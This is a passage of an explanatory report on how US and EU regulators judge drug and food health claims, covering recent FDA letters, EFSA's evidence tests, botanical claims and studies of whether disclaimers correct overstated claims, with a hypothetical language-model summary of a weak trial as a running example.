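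The list is more specific than the FTC's six factors, but applying it still takes judgment. Software could easily check whether an advertisement mentions that the participants were healthy, but it would have more trouble deciding whether a study was "inadequate in design, scope, or conduct" under (e)(7)(i), which requires knowledge of the field. The list also deals almost entirely with claims that make the drug look better than it is. A summary that wrongly dismissed an effective treatment could harm patients too, but the drafters hardly needed to prohibit that because a company has little reason to disparage its own drug.

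### Claims that go beyond the label

A label cannot include everything known about a drug. Industry lawyers long complained that the FDA in effect required as much evidence for a promotional claim as for approval, and that this suppressed accurate information. The FDA now accepts less evidence for some statements, depending on their subject, audience and purpose.

| What the company communicates | Audience | Evidence required |
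|---|---|---|
| That the drug is effective for a new use, in ordinary promotion | Anyone | Substantial evidence, and FDA approval of the use |
| Further information about an approved use, consistent with the label | Anyone | Scientifically appropriate and statistically sound evidence |
| Scientific information about an unapproved use of an approved drug | Health professionals | Scientifically sound studies, with full disclosures |
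| Economic information related to an approved use | Insurers and similar bodies | Competent and reliable scientific evidence |

The FDA's 2018 guidance on communications consistent with labeling covers facts that the label omits but does not contradict, such as how quickly an approved drug starts to work. FDA staff check whether a company's statement conflicts with the use, patients, dose or directions on the label, whether it makes harm more likely, and whether patients could still use the drug safely and effectively by following the label. If the statement passes, the supporting study need not meet the standard for approval, but it must be good enough to support the particular claim. A company cannot make up for an inadequate study by disclosing its faults.

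In January 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on what companies may tell health professionals about unapproved uses of approved drugs. A cancer doctor may want to read a trial of a drug in a type of tumor its label does not mention, particularly if approved treatments have failed. The company may share such research if the study is scientifically sound, but it should keep the material separate from its promotion. It should also state that the FDA has not approved the use, list the approved uses and serious risks, and describe the study's limitations and any contrary findings. If the company follows these recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication alone as evidence that the company is marketing the drug for the unapproved use.

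Congress set the rule for economic information, and the FDA explained it in separate guidance in 2018. A company might estimate for an insurer how many hospital admissions its drug would prevent and how much money that would save. Such estimates often combine trial results with assumptions about prices and patients' behavior, so a single randomized trial could not prove them. The statute requires "competent and reliable scientific evidence," the phrase the FTC uses for health claims, but an economic estimate can be based on modeling that experts in health economics accept. The information must relate to an approved use, and the company must point out any important differences between the information and the drug's label.

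These exceptions for professionals assume that the audience can judge the evidence. A doctor can read a trial's methods and an insurer can ask for the assumptions behind a cost estimate, but most patients can do neither. A company knows whom it is addressing, while a general-purpose chatbot may give the same answer to a cardiologist and to someone choosing a treatment. The guidances also carry less legal weight than the regulation. According to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory affairs professionals, FDA guidance binds neither companies nor the agency, although companies often follow it as if it were law.

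### The reasoning in recent FDA letters

When the FDA objects to an advertisement, it explains why in a letter to the company and publishes the letter. It sends untitled letters for most violations and warning letters for more serious ones. It has issued many more of both since it began a crackdown on consumer drug advertising in September 2025. The letters contain the agency's allegations, which companies may dispute, and show how its staff reason from a few words in a commercial to a fault in the evidence.

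In December 2025 the FDA objected to a commercial for Cobenfy, a schizophrenia drug from Bristol Myers Squibb. The narrator promised "overall improvement across a range of schizophrenia symptoms" while the screen showed overlapping circles marked "positive symptoms" and "negative symptoms." Positive symptoms include delusions and hearing voices, and negative symptoms include low motivation and lack of emotion. The main trials compared Cobenfy with placebo over five weeks and measured the change in a total score covering 30 symptoms. That total can fall when only some symptoms improve, so a lower score does not show that the drug helps with both kinds. The patients were also in acute episodes, and someone who stops hearing threatening voices may become more sociable for that reason, even if the drug has no direct effect on negative symptoms.

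FDA staff also objected to the line "If you still have symptoms, be bold and ask your healthcare provider about Cobenfy." They took it to mean that Cobenfy works for people whom other antipsychotic drugs have not helped, but the trials did not specifically enroll such patients or compare Cobenfy with another antipsychotic. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin traced the objection to the word "still" and suggested that the company might have meant anyone who continues to have symptoms (*FDA Continues Crack Down on DTC Advertising*, National Law Review, 2026). Both readings are reasonable, so the company would need evidence for each under the FTC's approach, and the FDA's objection has the same effect here.

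The letters about Anktiva, a bladder cancer drug, concern numbers the company took from a real study. On its websites, the company advertised that 84% of patients who responded to treatment still had their bladders after 36 months, and that "disease-specific overall survival" at that point was 99%. All the patients in the study received the drug, so there was no comparison group. In its letter of January 2026, the FDA called both results uninterpretable because many of these patients might have survived or kept their bladders without Anktiva. In a footnote, the company urged readers to interpret the figures "with caution" and mentioned the lack of a comparison group, but the FDA did not consider this enough.

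The FDA had nevertheless approved Anktiva based on a different result from the same study, the disappearance of tumor cells that surgeons had not removed. Such cells are unlikely to disappear without treatment. According to the label, 62% of 77 patients had a complete response, and 40% of those who responded remained free of detectable disease for at least two years. A study may therefore be adequate evidence for one outcome but not for another, even when it reports both accurately.

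The company's executive chairman, Patrick Soon-Shiong, went much further on a podcast that month, saying that Anktiva "actually can treat all cancers." In March, the FDA sent the warning letter, which compares such statements with the label point by point. The label covers one type of bladder cancer in adults whose disease has not responded to BCG, a standard treatment, and requires that Anktiva be given with BCG. Researchers had also tested Anktiva alone, but stopped early because it seemed unlikely to work. Soon-Shiong had described the drug as something "you inject subcutaneously" (under the skin), but the label forbids this and directs doctors to put it into the bladder.

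Other letters from 2026 concern more ordinary claims that a careless summary of the same trials could easily repeat. A commercial for the bowel disease drug Tremfya said that about one in two patients were in remission after a year. According to Covington & Burling, FDA staff pointed out that this figure covered only people who had responded in the first 12 weeks, and that 38% to 39% of patients had not responded by then. If half of the roughly 61% who did respond were in remission a year later, they were about 31% of everyone who started treatment.

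The makers of Vyvgart Hytrulo, a drug for a nerve disorder, advertised a 61% lower "risk" that symptoms would get worse. The trial had measured how long patients went before their symptoms got worse, which FDA staff considered different from risk. If placebo patients got worse after three months and treated patients after nine, for example, the drug would have delayed the decline, but everyone in both groups would still have got worse within a year.

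The website for the heart drug Amvuttra advertised that it was "proven to help people with ATTR-CM live longer," with a 36% lower risk of death over three and a half years. Covington & Burling report that the randomized comparison lasted only three years. Over the next six months, patients in the placebo group switched to Amvuttra, leaving no untreated group by the end. FDA staff objected that other differences could explain the later results. The drug may well prolong life, and the randomized part of the trial may show that, but the advertised figure included data from a period that could not establish the effect.

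### A disputed precedent

The FDA's objections are weaker when the facts in an advertisement are all correct and the alleged overstatement depends on how viewers might interpret them. In February 2026, the FDA objected to a video in which one actor played Ozempic, a diabetes drug, and another played "other GLP-1s," competing drugs in the same class. A third man announced that Ozempic had "the most FDA-approved uses" for adults with type 2 diabetes and told the competitor that it had fewer, and the competitor responded with a bird call.

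FDA staff gave two reasons for calling the comparison misleading. Two of Ozempic's uses are only for people who also have heart or kidney disease, but the opening claim suggested that every use was for anyone with type 2 diabetes. The video also implied that Ozempic works better than its competitors, although the trials behind those two uses had compared it with placebo. Staff found the same implication in the actors' clothes, which were bright orange for Ozempic and dull gray for its competitor. They also found it in the bird call, which they thought made other drugs seem not worth discussing seriously.

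*New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, argues that the FDA has reversed a position it took in 2005. That year the agency accepted the advertising claim "No other antihistamine is approved to treat more allergies than Zyrtec," on the ground that it does not object to truthful, nonmisleading statements about approved uses. Sidley also doubts that the agency had any evidence of how viewers would interpret the Ozempic video.

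The complete 2005 letter supports only part of this argument. The FDA accepted the sentence about Zyrtec but still found the advertisements misleading. They showed a sneezing man "on the wrong allergy medicine" beside a woman who was "on top of things" with Zyrtec. The correct comparison of approved uses did not undo the impression that Zyrtec worked better. FDA staff also explained that a missing use on a competitor's label does not mean the competitor failed a test for that use. The same reasoning applies to Ozempic, since a company may never have sought approval for a use for which its drug would work.

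The FDA has still changed its position in one respect. In 2005, it accepted the comparison of approved uses and objected to the claims around it, but in 2026 it counted the comparison itself among the misleading claims. Sidley mentions FDA research that might justify this change. In experiments with advertisements for an invented drug, people thought the drug worked better after seeing a comparison of approved uses, but the increase was significant only for video advertisements. The Zyrtec advertisements were in print and the Ozempic one was a video, which could support the FDA's newer position. However, the Ozempic letter cites no such research, and the researchers called for further study when they published their findings.

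The dispute resembles the one over POM's advertisements, in which trained readers could not agree on what the company had claimed. Although the approved label settles what the evidence shows, people can still disagree about what a joke or an orange shirt conveys.

### If X is a prescription drug

The verdict on "clinically shown to lower blood pressure after 60" depends on what the FDA has already approved.

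If the trial of 120 people were the only evidence that X works, the FDA would not approve X for blood pressure, because the primary outcome showed no significant effect and a finding in one of eight unplanned subgroups is not substantial evidence. X would have no label, and the company could not lawfully sell it or promote it as effective.

X might instead be on the market for another condition, such as migraine. The slogan would then suggest a use outside the label, which (e)(4)(i)(a) forbids even if the claim later proves correct. Under the 2025 guidance, the company might be able to share the trial with doctors as scientific information. It would have to disclose that the overall result was not significant and that the researchers chose the subgroup afterwards, so the trial would give doctors little reason to prescribe X.

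The answer is less obvious if earlier large trials have led the FDA to approve X for hypertension in adults, including older people. The language model's sentence, "X lowers blood pressure in older adults," would then agree with the label, at least for people with hypertension. The company could use the sentence with suitable risk information, because the earlier trials would support it. But agreeing with the label would not make the sentence a faithful summary of the small trial.

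Even then, the company could not use the small trial to prove its slogan, because the subgroup analysis is the kind of retrospective search that (e)(7)(iii) covers. Covington & Burling report that FDA staff raised a similar objection in May 2026 to a commercial for the leukemia drug Brukinsa. The staff thought its scenes of a smiling woman on a mountaintop implied a better quality of life, and pointed out that the researchers had not planned a test of that result or corrected for the number of comparisons. If the company's slogan also suggested that X works especially well after 60, (e)(6)(i) would require substantial evidence of a difference between age groups.

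An advertisement aimed at older people must also sufficiently emphasize the side effects that particularly affect them (paragraph (e)(7)(x)). Drugs that lower blood pressure can cause dizziness and falls, which are more dangerous at 75 than at 40. Neither the slogan nor the model's sentence mentions any risk.

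## How the European Union approves health claims on food

In the European Union, officials approve the health claim itself before it can appear on food, whereas for a prescription drug in the United States, the FDA approves a document about the evidence and the company writes its own advertisements to fit. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006) bans every health claim not on an official list of authorized claims (Article 10(1)). A company that prints an unlisted claim on a cereal box breaks the law even if the claim is true and backed by excellent evidence.

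A health claim is any commercial message, including a picture or symbol, that "states, suggests or implies" a link between a food and health. A company may refer to general well-being only if it adds a specific claim from the list of approved claims. The European Parliament and Council also banned some claims regardless of the evidence, including claims about how much weight a product will take off and claims that an individual doctor recommends it.

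Article 13 covers claims about body functions, psychological functions and weight control. Article 14 covers claims about children's development and about reducing the risk of disease. A claim about reducing disease risk must refer to a risk factor, such as high cholesterol, because EU law forbids companies from saying that a food prevents, treats or cures a disease.

### From dossier to decision

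In July 2025, green kiwifruit became the first fresh fruit with an authorized EU health claim (Fortuna, 2025, *Green kiwis earn EU's first-ever fruit health claim for keeping you regular*). The applicant, the New Zealand fruit company Zespri, had started collecting evidence more than 15 years earlier. Its dossier contained 18 human intervention studies, in which researchers give people a food and measure the effect (Vakblad Voedingsindustrie, 2025, *EU confirms digestive health benefits of kiwi*).

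A company sends its dossier to the food authority of one member state. Zespri chose Belgium, according to EFSA's opinion, *Green kiwifruit (lat. Actinidia deliciosa var. Hayward) and maintenance of normal defecation* (Turck, Castenmiller and colleagues, 2021). The dossier must propose the wording of the claim and include other relevant studies as well as those the company relies on. The national authority forwards it to EFSA, which has five months to give an opinion but can pause that period while it waits for more information. EFSA publishes the opinion, and anyone may send comments to the Commission within 30 days. After a favorable opinion on a new function claim, the Commission has two months to consult the member states and decide.

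The Commission can miss that deadline by years. EFSA published its favorable opinion on kiwifruit on June 11, 2021, and the Commission authorized the claim on July 30, 2025. The law firm ALTIUS's *Two kiwis a day to chase constipation away* (2025) puts the whole procedure at five years.

Once a claim is on the list, any company that meets its conditions may normally use it. If the claim depended on the applicant's confidential data, the applicant can keep it exclusive for five years. EFSA can later review whether the evidence still supports a listed claim, and the Commission can change or revoke it.

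*Scientific and technical guidance* (2021), EFSA's manual for applicants, explains the new transparency rules for applications submitted since March 27, 2021. Companies must notify EFSA of the studies they commission to support an application, which would make it harder for a company in POM's position to leave out two disappointing trials.

### EFSA's three questions

EFSA's panel of nutrition experts assesses the evidence and explains its method in *General scientific guidance for stakeholders on health claim applications* (2016). A claim must pass three tests, on the food, the effect and the causal link between them. If it fails either of the first two, the panel does not examine the causal link.

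The panel first asks exactly what the food is. For a plant extract, the company must give the Latin name, the part of the plant and the manufacturing process. For a bacterium, it must identify the strain as well as the species. The panel needs these details to tell whether the studies tested the same product, and inspectors need them to check whether a product in a shop is the one EFSA assessed.

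The claimed effect must be specific, beneficial to the people who will eat the food, and measurable in them. "Gut health" is too vague. A change in the mix of gut bacteria is measurable, but it is not a benefit in itself. In one application, the panel agreed that stopping certain bacteria from sticking to the lining of the urinary tract would be beneficial, but it could not evaluate the claim because it had no generally accepted method for measuring this in people.

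Finally, the panel asks whether eating the food causes the effect in the intended consumers and under the proposed conditions of use. It considers how strong and consistent the effect is, whether larger amounts have larger effects, and whether there is a plausible biological mechanism. Human studies are essential, and well-conducted randomized trials rank highest. Animal and laboratory studies count only as support for human studies that show an effect. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, may help set the dose, but the panel examines the individual studies itself and has not relied on a meta-analysis to decide whether the food works.

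### How much evidence is enough

The panel can reach one of three conclusions:

- **Established:** the evidence is convincing and sufficient to show cause and effect.
- **Insufficient:** some evidence favors the claim, but it is neither convincing nor sufficient.
- **Not established:** no evidence favors the claim, or at most very little does.

The panel has no formula for judging applications. It does not grade the evidence or require a fixed number of studies. Its guidance describes three successful applications, each with a different weakness.

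| Claim | Evidence the panel accepted | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arabinoxylan, a cereal fiber, reduces the rise in blood sugar after meals | One good trial in which the effect varied with the dose, a human study of a related outcome, and strong evidence for a mechanism | Only one trial measured the claimed effect directly |
| Limicol, a branded product, reduces LDL ("bad") cholesterol | Three good trials with consistent results | No evidence for a mechanism |
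| EPA and DHA, two omega-3 fatty acids, help maintain normal heart function | Many observational studies with consistent results, plus human intervention studies | The intervention studies involved patients taking medication |

The FTC would probably accept similar evidence for the first two claims. In the omega-3 case, the panel accepted observational studies of the general population together with experiments on patients, but under its guidance the FTC would first ask whether trials in the intended consumers were feasible.

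Alzchem Trostberg, a German company, proposed a claim for creatine, a compound that many athletes take for strength: "Daily creatine supplementation can contribute to improved cognitive function." In November 2024, EFSA concluded that cause and effect had "not been established" for memory, attention, processing speed or any other part of cognition it considered. The European Commission refused the claim on May 26, 2026, in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2026/1118*.

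Although the company worded its claim cautiously, EFSA still had to decide whether creatine causes an improvement, and the Commission recorded the refused claim as "Creatine supplementation improves cognitive function." The EU list has no category for claims with promising but limited evidence, whereas US food law allows some qualified claims.

EFSA's panel gave the middle verdict to a fiber product called Frutalose. Its maker wanted to claim that it maintains normal defecation by increasing stool frequency, almost the same effect as the one claimed for kiwifruit. In *Frutalose®, a mixture of fructans obtained from enzymatic hydrolysis of chicory inulin*, the panel accepted the description of the product and agreed that the effect is beneficial, but found insufficient evidence that Frutalose causes it.

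Neither "insufficient" nor "not established" supports adding a claim to the list. The difference still matters to a company deciding whether to pay for another trial, and it would matter to the reader of an AI research summary. "Some evidence suggests that Frutalose helps, but it is not convincing" would accurately summarize EFSA's view, although the maker could not use that sentence in advertising.

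### What an authorized claim fixes

An authorized claim works like a database record. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1560* (2025) contains the details of one for kiwifruit.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Food | Green kiwifruit, Hayward variety |
| Claim | "Consumption of green kiwifruit contributes to normal bowel function by increasing stool frequency" |
| Permitted form | Fresh fruit, either whole or only peeled or cut |
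| Minimum amount | 200 grams of flesh |
| Information for consumers | The benefit comes from eating 200 grams of fresh flesh a day |
| Scientific basis | Reference to EFSA's opinion |

The entry does not support the same claim for kiwi juice, dried kiwi or golden kiwifruit. It also has no separate field for who should benefit. The Commission states in its reasons for the decision that this is the general population, so a program that read only the table would miss it.

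For most substances, EFSA bases the amount on the smallest dose that consistently produced the effect in human studies. It also checks that people could reasonably eat that much as part of a balanced diet. The company must tell consumers how much to eat and mention the importance of a varied diet and a healthy lifestyle. Where relevant, it must also say who should avoid the product and warn against eating too much.

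The wording of a claim can change before approval. In an earlier European Commission draft, the claim read "green kiwifruit maintains normal defecation." Zespri asked for more consumer-friendly wording, and EFSA confirmed that the final wording still reflected the evidence. EFSA checks only the science, so a sentence it considers accurate may still confuse shoppers. The Commission and the member states judge whether people will understand it.

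After a claim is approved, companies may reword it only if the new wording means the same thing to consumers. Fortuna's headline, "keeping you regular," probably passes this test. ALTIUS's headline about chasing constipation away probably does not, because it suggests that kiwifruit treats a medical complaint. ALTIUS's headline also specifies two kiwis, but the claim's condition of use is 200 grams of flesh, which two small ones might not provide. Software could easily compare the food and the dose with the official entry, but deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing takes judgment.

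The Commission's public register of health claims also lists refused claims and the reasons for refusing them. A system that looked only at authorized claims could not tell whether EFSA had rejected a missing claim or never examined it.

### The objection that food is not a drug

Critics argue that EFSA judges food as if it were medicine. Drugs often produce large effects in sick people within weeks, while nutrients may have small effects in healthy people over decades. Companies have also complained to EFSA that claims must address healthy consumers, although researchers have tested many foods in patients, who have more room to improve. They also object that even when the strongest evidence shows that fewer people become ill, they can mention only a risk factor.

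In *General scientific guidance for stakeholders on health claim applications*, EFSA's panel says it accepts different evidence where the subject requires it. It does not ask for randomized trials of essential nutrients, which the body needs and cannot make in adequate amounts. Depriving people of a vitamin would be unethical, and giving more to people who already get enough would not change the function that depends on it. The panel instead relies on established knowledge, including case reports of deficiency and animal experiments.

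The panel also uses studies of patients when the effect should occur in healthy people too. For example, trials in obese people can support a claim about weight loss for overweight adults, but studies of treatments for arthritis symptoms cannot support a claim about healthy joints, because the treatment may act on the disease. For some claims about risk factors, the panel may also use studies that count cases of disease, even though the company cannot mention the disease rate in its claim.

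This answers much of the criticism for vitamins and minerals, but it can also let an accurate claim give a misleading net impression. Vitamin C has an authorized claim for normal immune function because people need it for that function, and a product needs only a significant amount to use the claim. By the panel's own reasoning, extra vitamin C does nothing for this function in someone who already gets enough. A shopper who reads the claim on a packet of tablets may conclude that the extra vitamin C would help.

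The objection is stronger for other substances, such as plant compounds. Healthy people with normal blood pressure have little room to improve, and the panel concedes that an effect may be impossible to measure in some of them. The panel reasons that blood pressure and cholesterol tend to worsen with age, so a food that lowers them in people at risk may help others keep them normal for longer. The trials of arabinoxylan and Limicol show that companies can test at least some foods in this way. Neither point helps much with benefits that take decades to appear.

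### When accepted science is not enough

Some claims are unlawful even if the science behind them is sound. Deutsches Weintor, a German wine cooperative, described a wine as easily digestible because of its mild acidity. The regulation forbids health claims for drinks with more than 1.2% alcohol. In 2012, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, held that the description was a health claim and was banned even if true. The label mentioned an advantage of the wine but not the dangers of drinking alcohol.

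Dextro Energy, which sells glucose products, applied to make claims that glucose contributes to normal energy metabolism. EFSA supported the claims, but the Commission refused them because they would encourage people to eat more sugar, against the advice of health authorities. The regulation allows the Commission to consider "other legitimate factors" besides the evidence, and the EU courts upheld its decision in 2016 and 2017.

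So a claim may be well substantiated even if it is not on the Commission's list. For example, a chatbot that explained how glucose contributes to energy metabolism would not be overstating the research. A developer who wanted to check claims against EU decisions would need EFSA's scientific opinions as well as the list.

In 2016, the Court of Justice also ruled that the regulation covers commercial communications to health professionals. Innova Vital had written to doctors to promote vitamin D drops, and argued that the regulation protected only consumers. Doctors do not necessarily know the latest research on every food, and they may pass a misleading claim on to their patients. The FDA is more willing to rely on a doctor's training when a company shares research on unapproved uses of a drug. The EU regulation does not cover non-commercial communications, such as an ordinary scientific paper.

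### The botanical backlog

The first list of function claims came from claims already on the market. By 2008, the member states had sent the Commission about 44,000 of them, which it reduced to 4,637 entries by removing duplicates and combining similar claims. EFSA's *Updated claims guidance ‘will benefit consumers and applicants’* reports that the agency had evaluated nearly 3,000 function claims by January 2016, along with more than 250 other applications. The Commission's list of May 2012 contained 222 authorized claims. Most of the claims that EFSA assessed were unsuccessful, though dividing 222 by 3,000 would not give the pass rate, because several entries could lead to a single authorized claim.

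More than 2,000 claims about botanicals (plant and herbal substances) are still awaiting evaluation. According to Food Compliance International's *The CJEU clarifies use of health claims on botanicals* (2025), the Commission suspended their evaluation in 2010, mainly because the claims lacked human intervention studies. In 2012 it put them on an "on-hold" list. Companies may continue to use many of these claims under transitional rules, on their own responsibility and subject to national law. As a result, a botanical claim can remain on a package without being assessed, even though a claim for another ingredient must be removed if EFSA finds its evidence insufficient.

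The Court of Justice limited this arrangement in *Novel Nutriology GmbH v Verband Sozialer Wettbewerb eV* (2025). Novel Nutriology sold a supplement with saffron and melon extracts. Its website described an open study, in which 50 people knowingly took the saffron extract for 30 days. After two weeks, 77% reported better emotional balance and a happier, more optimistic mood. The advertisement mentioned no comparison group. A trade association sued in Hamburg and won, and the company appealed.

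The Court of Justice ruled that botanical claims remain forbidden until the Commission finishes its work, unless they qualify under the transitional rules. Some German courts had thought the ban could not apply while the Commission's inaction made approval impossible. For claims about mood and other psychological functions that no member state had evaluated, the transitional rules require an application before January 19, 2008. The application for the saffron extract dated from January 2009, and nobody had applied for the melon extract.

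Novel Nutriology's advertisement may have reported its study accurately, including the number of participants, the dose and the duration. The FTC and the FDA would have asked what claims the results could support. Under the EU regulation, the German courts could stop the advertisement without evaluating the study, because the claims were neither on the list nor covered by the transitional rules.

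The court considered this a proportionate limit on business freedom because the company could still sell its product and had once had a chance to use the transitional rules. Parziale (2025), in a commentary on the case, notes that the ban applies regardless of administrative delays. The ban protects consumers from untested claims, but it is hard on a company that now has good trials of a botanical and no working procedure for submitting them. In a 2020 review, the Commission had already concluded that the suspension harmed both businesses and consumer protection.

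One proposal for ending the delay over botanical health claims is to accept a long history of traditional use as evidence. Citeline's *European Commission Must Decide If 'Traditional Use' Can Break Botanicals Deadlock* reports that Alie de Boer and Karin Lenssen, in a paper for the European Parliament's research service, argue that this could work but would raise further regulatory problems. Long use may reveal some dangers, but without a comparison group it is weak evidence that a plant works, so accepting it would clear the backlog by lowering the standard of evidence.

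The European Commission has not taken up this option in its recent reforms. Its *Simplification Omnibus Package* (December 2025) proposes changes to ten food and feed regulations, but not to the health claims regulation. The industry group FoodDrinkEurope complained in *EU food and feed simplification must work for the whole food chain* (2025) that the package did not go far enough, and asked for a broader one in 2026. NutraIngredients' *European supplement regulations to watch in 2026* (January 2026) still listed the botanical claims among the industry's concerns. By July, according to Nicolle's *Supplement industry pushes for flexibility ahead of new EU regulations* (2026), the main changes ahead for supplement makers were rules on packaging and on maximum amounts of vitamins and minerals.

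### If X is a food ingredient

Suppose a company advertises a drink containing X as "clinically shown to lower blood pressure after 60." If no such claim is on the list of authorized claims, the slogan is illegal, and a court need not look at the trial. The slogan would still be illegal if the company added the number of participants and the missed primary outcome, because the advertisement would still suggest a link between X and health.

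The company could apply for authorization. EFSA would want the exact composition of X and evidence that the company can manufacture it consistently. The effect would present little difficulty, because researchers can measure systolic blood pressure in people and the panel already accepts that lowering it is beneficial, since this reduces the risk of heart disease and stroke. A claim for people over 60 is also possible in principle, since a target population may be an age group.

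The application would fail on cause and effect, because its only support is one unplanned subgroup result. The panel would also check whether both groups had taken part in the same seasons, because blood pressure varies over the year. If some participants had hypertension or took medication, the company would need to explain why the result should apply to healthy people. X would not go on the list whether the panel called the evidence "insufficient" or found the subgroup result so weak that cause and effect was "not established."

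The language model's sentence, "X lowers blood pressure in older adults," would also be unlawful on the bottle. If new trials persuaded EFSA, and the Commission then authorized a claim with the same meaning, the company could print a similar sentence. It would have to sell X in the approved form and amount and state how much to consume. If the claim also referred to heart disease, the label would have to explain that the disease has multiple risk factors and that changing one of them may not help.

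## Whether qualifying words and disclaimers correct an overstated claim

The easiest way to repair an overstated sentence is to add a word or a short warning. The company selling Substance X could change "lowers" to "may lower," or call its evidence "preliminary," without running another trial. A language model can easily make the same change, and its developer can put a notice such as "AI can make mistakes" below every answer. A claim that states the limits of its evidence is called a qualified claim, and the qualification works only if readers take in those limits. US agencies have tested whether they do on thousands of people, largely because of a series of court rulings.

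### How the courts came to prefer disclaimers

In the 1990s, a US food or supplement label could link a nutrient to a lower risk of disease only if the FDA found "significant scientific agreement" that the evidence supported the claim. Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, who marketed supplements, challenged this rule after the FDA rejected four claims. The claims concerned antioxidants, fiber, omega-3 fatty acids and folic acid, according to The Tan Sheet's *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999). In January 1999, the D.C. Circuit's *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) held on free speech grounds that before rejecting such claims, the FDA must consider whether a disclaimer would keep them from misleading people. The court also told the FDA to explain what "significant scientific agreement" meant.

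The government had not argued that the supplements were dangerous, and the D.C. Circuit (1999) pointed this out again when it refused the government's request for a rehearing. The ruling therefore left open what the FDA could do about a claim that might lead someone to give up an effective medicine, which is one of the risks with X.

In 2002, another federal court went further, suggesting that a disclaimer might be enough even when only a third of the studies supported a claim. According to FDA Law Blog's *To Disclaim or Ban Outright* (2011), a later ruling let the FDA ban a claim outright if no evidence supported it, or if the evidence against it was of better quality. To ban a claim with some credible evidence, however, the FDA would need empirical proof that disclaimers fail, such as experiments on how shoppers read labels.

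### The FDA's four grades

The FDA set up a system for qualified health claims in 2003. A company submits its evidence, and FDA staff rank it. If the evidence is credible but falls short of significant scientific agreement, the agency may agree not to act against the claim, as long as the label includes wording the FDA has chosen. FDA's *Interim Procedures for Qualified Health Claims* (2003) gives a stock phrase for each of the three lower grades, though the wording on actual claims varied a little.

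| Grade | FDA's comfort with the evidence | Example | Words that limit the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | Calcium and osteoporosis | None |
| B | Moderate or good | Nuts and heart disease | "Scientific evidence suggests but does not prove" |
| C | Low | Antioxidant vitamins and some cancers | "FDA has determined that this evidence is limited and not conclusive" |
| D | Extremely low | Calcium and polyps in the colon or rectum | "FDA concludes that there is little scientific evidence" |

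All four claims also contain the word "may." The A-level claim reads "Diets rich in calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis," although the science behind it is well established. The FDA uses "may" because a disease has many causes and a nutrient will not protect everyone, but shoppers could easily think the word means that scientists are unsure. Because "may" appears at every grade, shoppers cannot use it to identify the weak claims.

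### The green tea dispute

Fleminger, a Connecticut tea company, wanted to advertise that green tea may reduce the risk of breast and prostate cancer. The FDA gave the evidence a grade of D. The wordings it first approved, in 2005, gave the number and quality of the studies, and each ran to more than 50 words. Fleminger considered them too technical. The company proposed to say that the FDA had found "credible evidence supporting this claim although the evidence is limited" (Carvajal, 2012, *FDA’s Qualified Health Claim For Green Tea and Breast/Prostate Cancer Found Unconstitutional*).

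The FDA instead chose a sentence that began "FDA does not agree that green tea may reduce that risk" and explained that there was very little evidence. Fleminger sued. In 2012 a federal judge in Connecticut ruled that the FDA could describe the evidence as very weak and block inaccurate claims, but could not make the company print a claim and then immediately deny it, according to The Incidental Economist's *The First Amendment, Green Tea & Cancer*. The agency redrafted the disclaimer, but Jonathan Emord, a Virginia lawyer, told NutraIngredients-USA (2012) that the new version still contradicted the claim.

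*Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* (Berhaupt-Glickstein, Hooker and Hallman, 2019) later tested these arguments in a survey of 1,335 Americans aged 55 and over. Each person was randomly assigned to read one of seven wordings that Fleminger, the FDA or the court had written. Half the participants read about green tea and cancer, and the others read the same words about an invented juice and an invented disease. Fleminger's wordings made people more willing to buy and led them to rate the evidence higher, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 12, compared with about 2 for the FDA's and the court's versions, although all seven described the same research.

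The judge had worried that "FDA does not agree" would cancel the claim. In the survey, 44% of those who read that version still thought it suggested that the drink was effective, a higher share than for any other wording by the FDA or the court. Only 19% and 13% thought so after reading the two long 2005 wordings, which Fleminger had called too technical. People also rated the evidence as stronger for green tea than for the invented juice, so their understanding of the label came partly from what they already believed.

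### Whether readers can tell the grades apart

Derby and Levy (2005) showed food labels to 1,920 shoppers at malls in five metropolitan areas for an FDA study, *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts*. Each shopper saw two products, one with a disclaimer and one without, and rated how certain the science was from 1 to 7. Some disclaimers gave the science a letter grade, either in a sentence or as a checked box on a chart. Others used adjectives instead, such as "promising but not conclusive" for a B and "very limited and preliminary" for a D.

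The adjectives did not convey how strong the evidence was. Shoppers who saw the D wording were about as confident in the science as those who saw the B wording, whether the disclaimer came before or after the claim. With both kinds of letter grade, shoppers' confidence followed the correct order. When Derby and Levy removed "may" from the unqualified claims, certainty rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

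The International Food Information Council Foundation, an industry-funded group, gave people an easier task. It showed them four claims together, one from each grade, and asked them to rank the claims by certainty. Only 22% succeeded, according to *Assessing Consumer Perceptions of Health Claims* (2006), an FTC staff review of five studies. Random guessing would give the right order about 4% of the time, so the wording conveyed some information. But a third of participants picked the D claim as the most certain, more than the quarter expected from random guessing.

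The FDA then ran a larger experiment with real claims, described in its *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims*. From March to May 2007, 7,440 adults each viewed one label online and rated the evidence on a five-point scale. The next table shows how much each disclaimer changed the average rating, compared with the same claim without a disclaimer. A disclaimer that works should produce a negative number.

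| Claim | Food, words | Food, letter grade | Supplement, words | Supplement, letter grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: omega-3 and heart disease | −0.83 | −0.23* | +0.31* | +0.52 |
| C: olive oil and heart disease | −1.35 | −1.22 | −0.68* | −1.13 |
| D: green tea and breast cancer | −1.60 | −2.22 | −1.32 | −1.62 |
| D: green tea and prostate cancer | −2.59 | −2.58 | −0.69* | −1.02 |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

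Words worked much better in this experiment than in the shopping malls, at least on food, probably in part because the D claims used the long green tea wordings from 2005, which described the studies instead of relying on adjectives. Neither words nor grades reliably separated established science (A) from good but incomplete evidence (B), and the FDA concluded that no scheme was entirely effective.

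### When a disclaimer raises belief

Some disclaimers made people more sure of a claim instead of less. In the shopping malls, a B grade on tuna with omega-3 and a C grade on eggs with selenium made people more certain of the science than the same claims with no grade. The 2007 experiment found the same effect for a B grade on omega-3 supplements.

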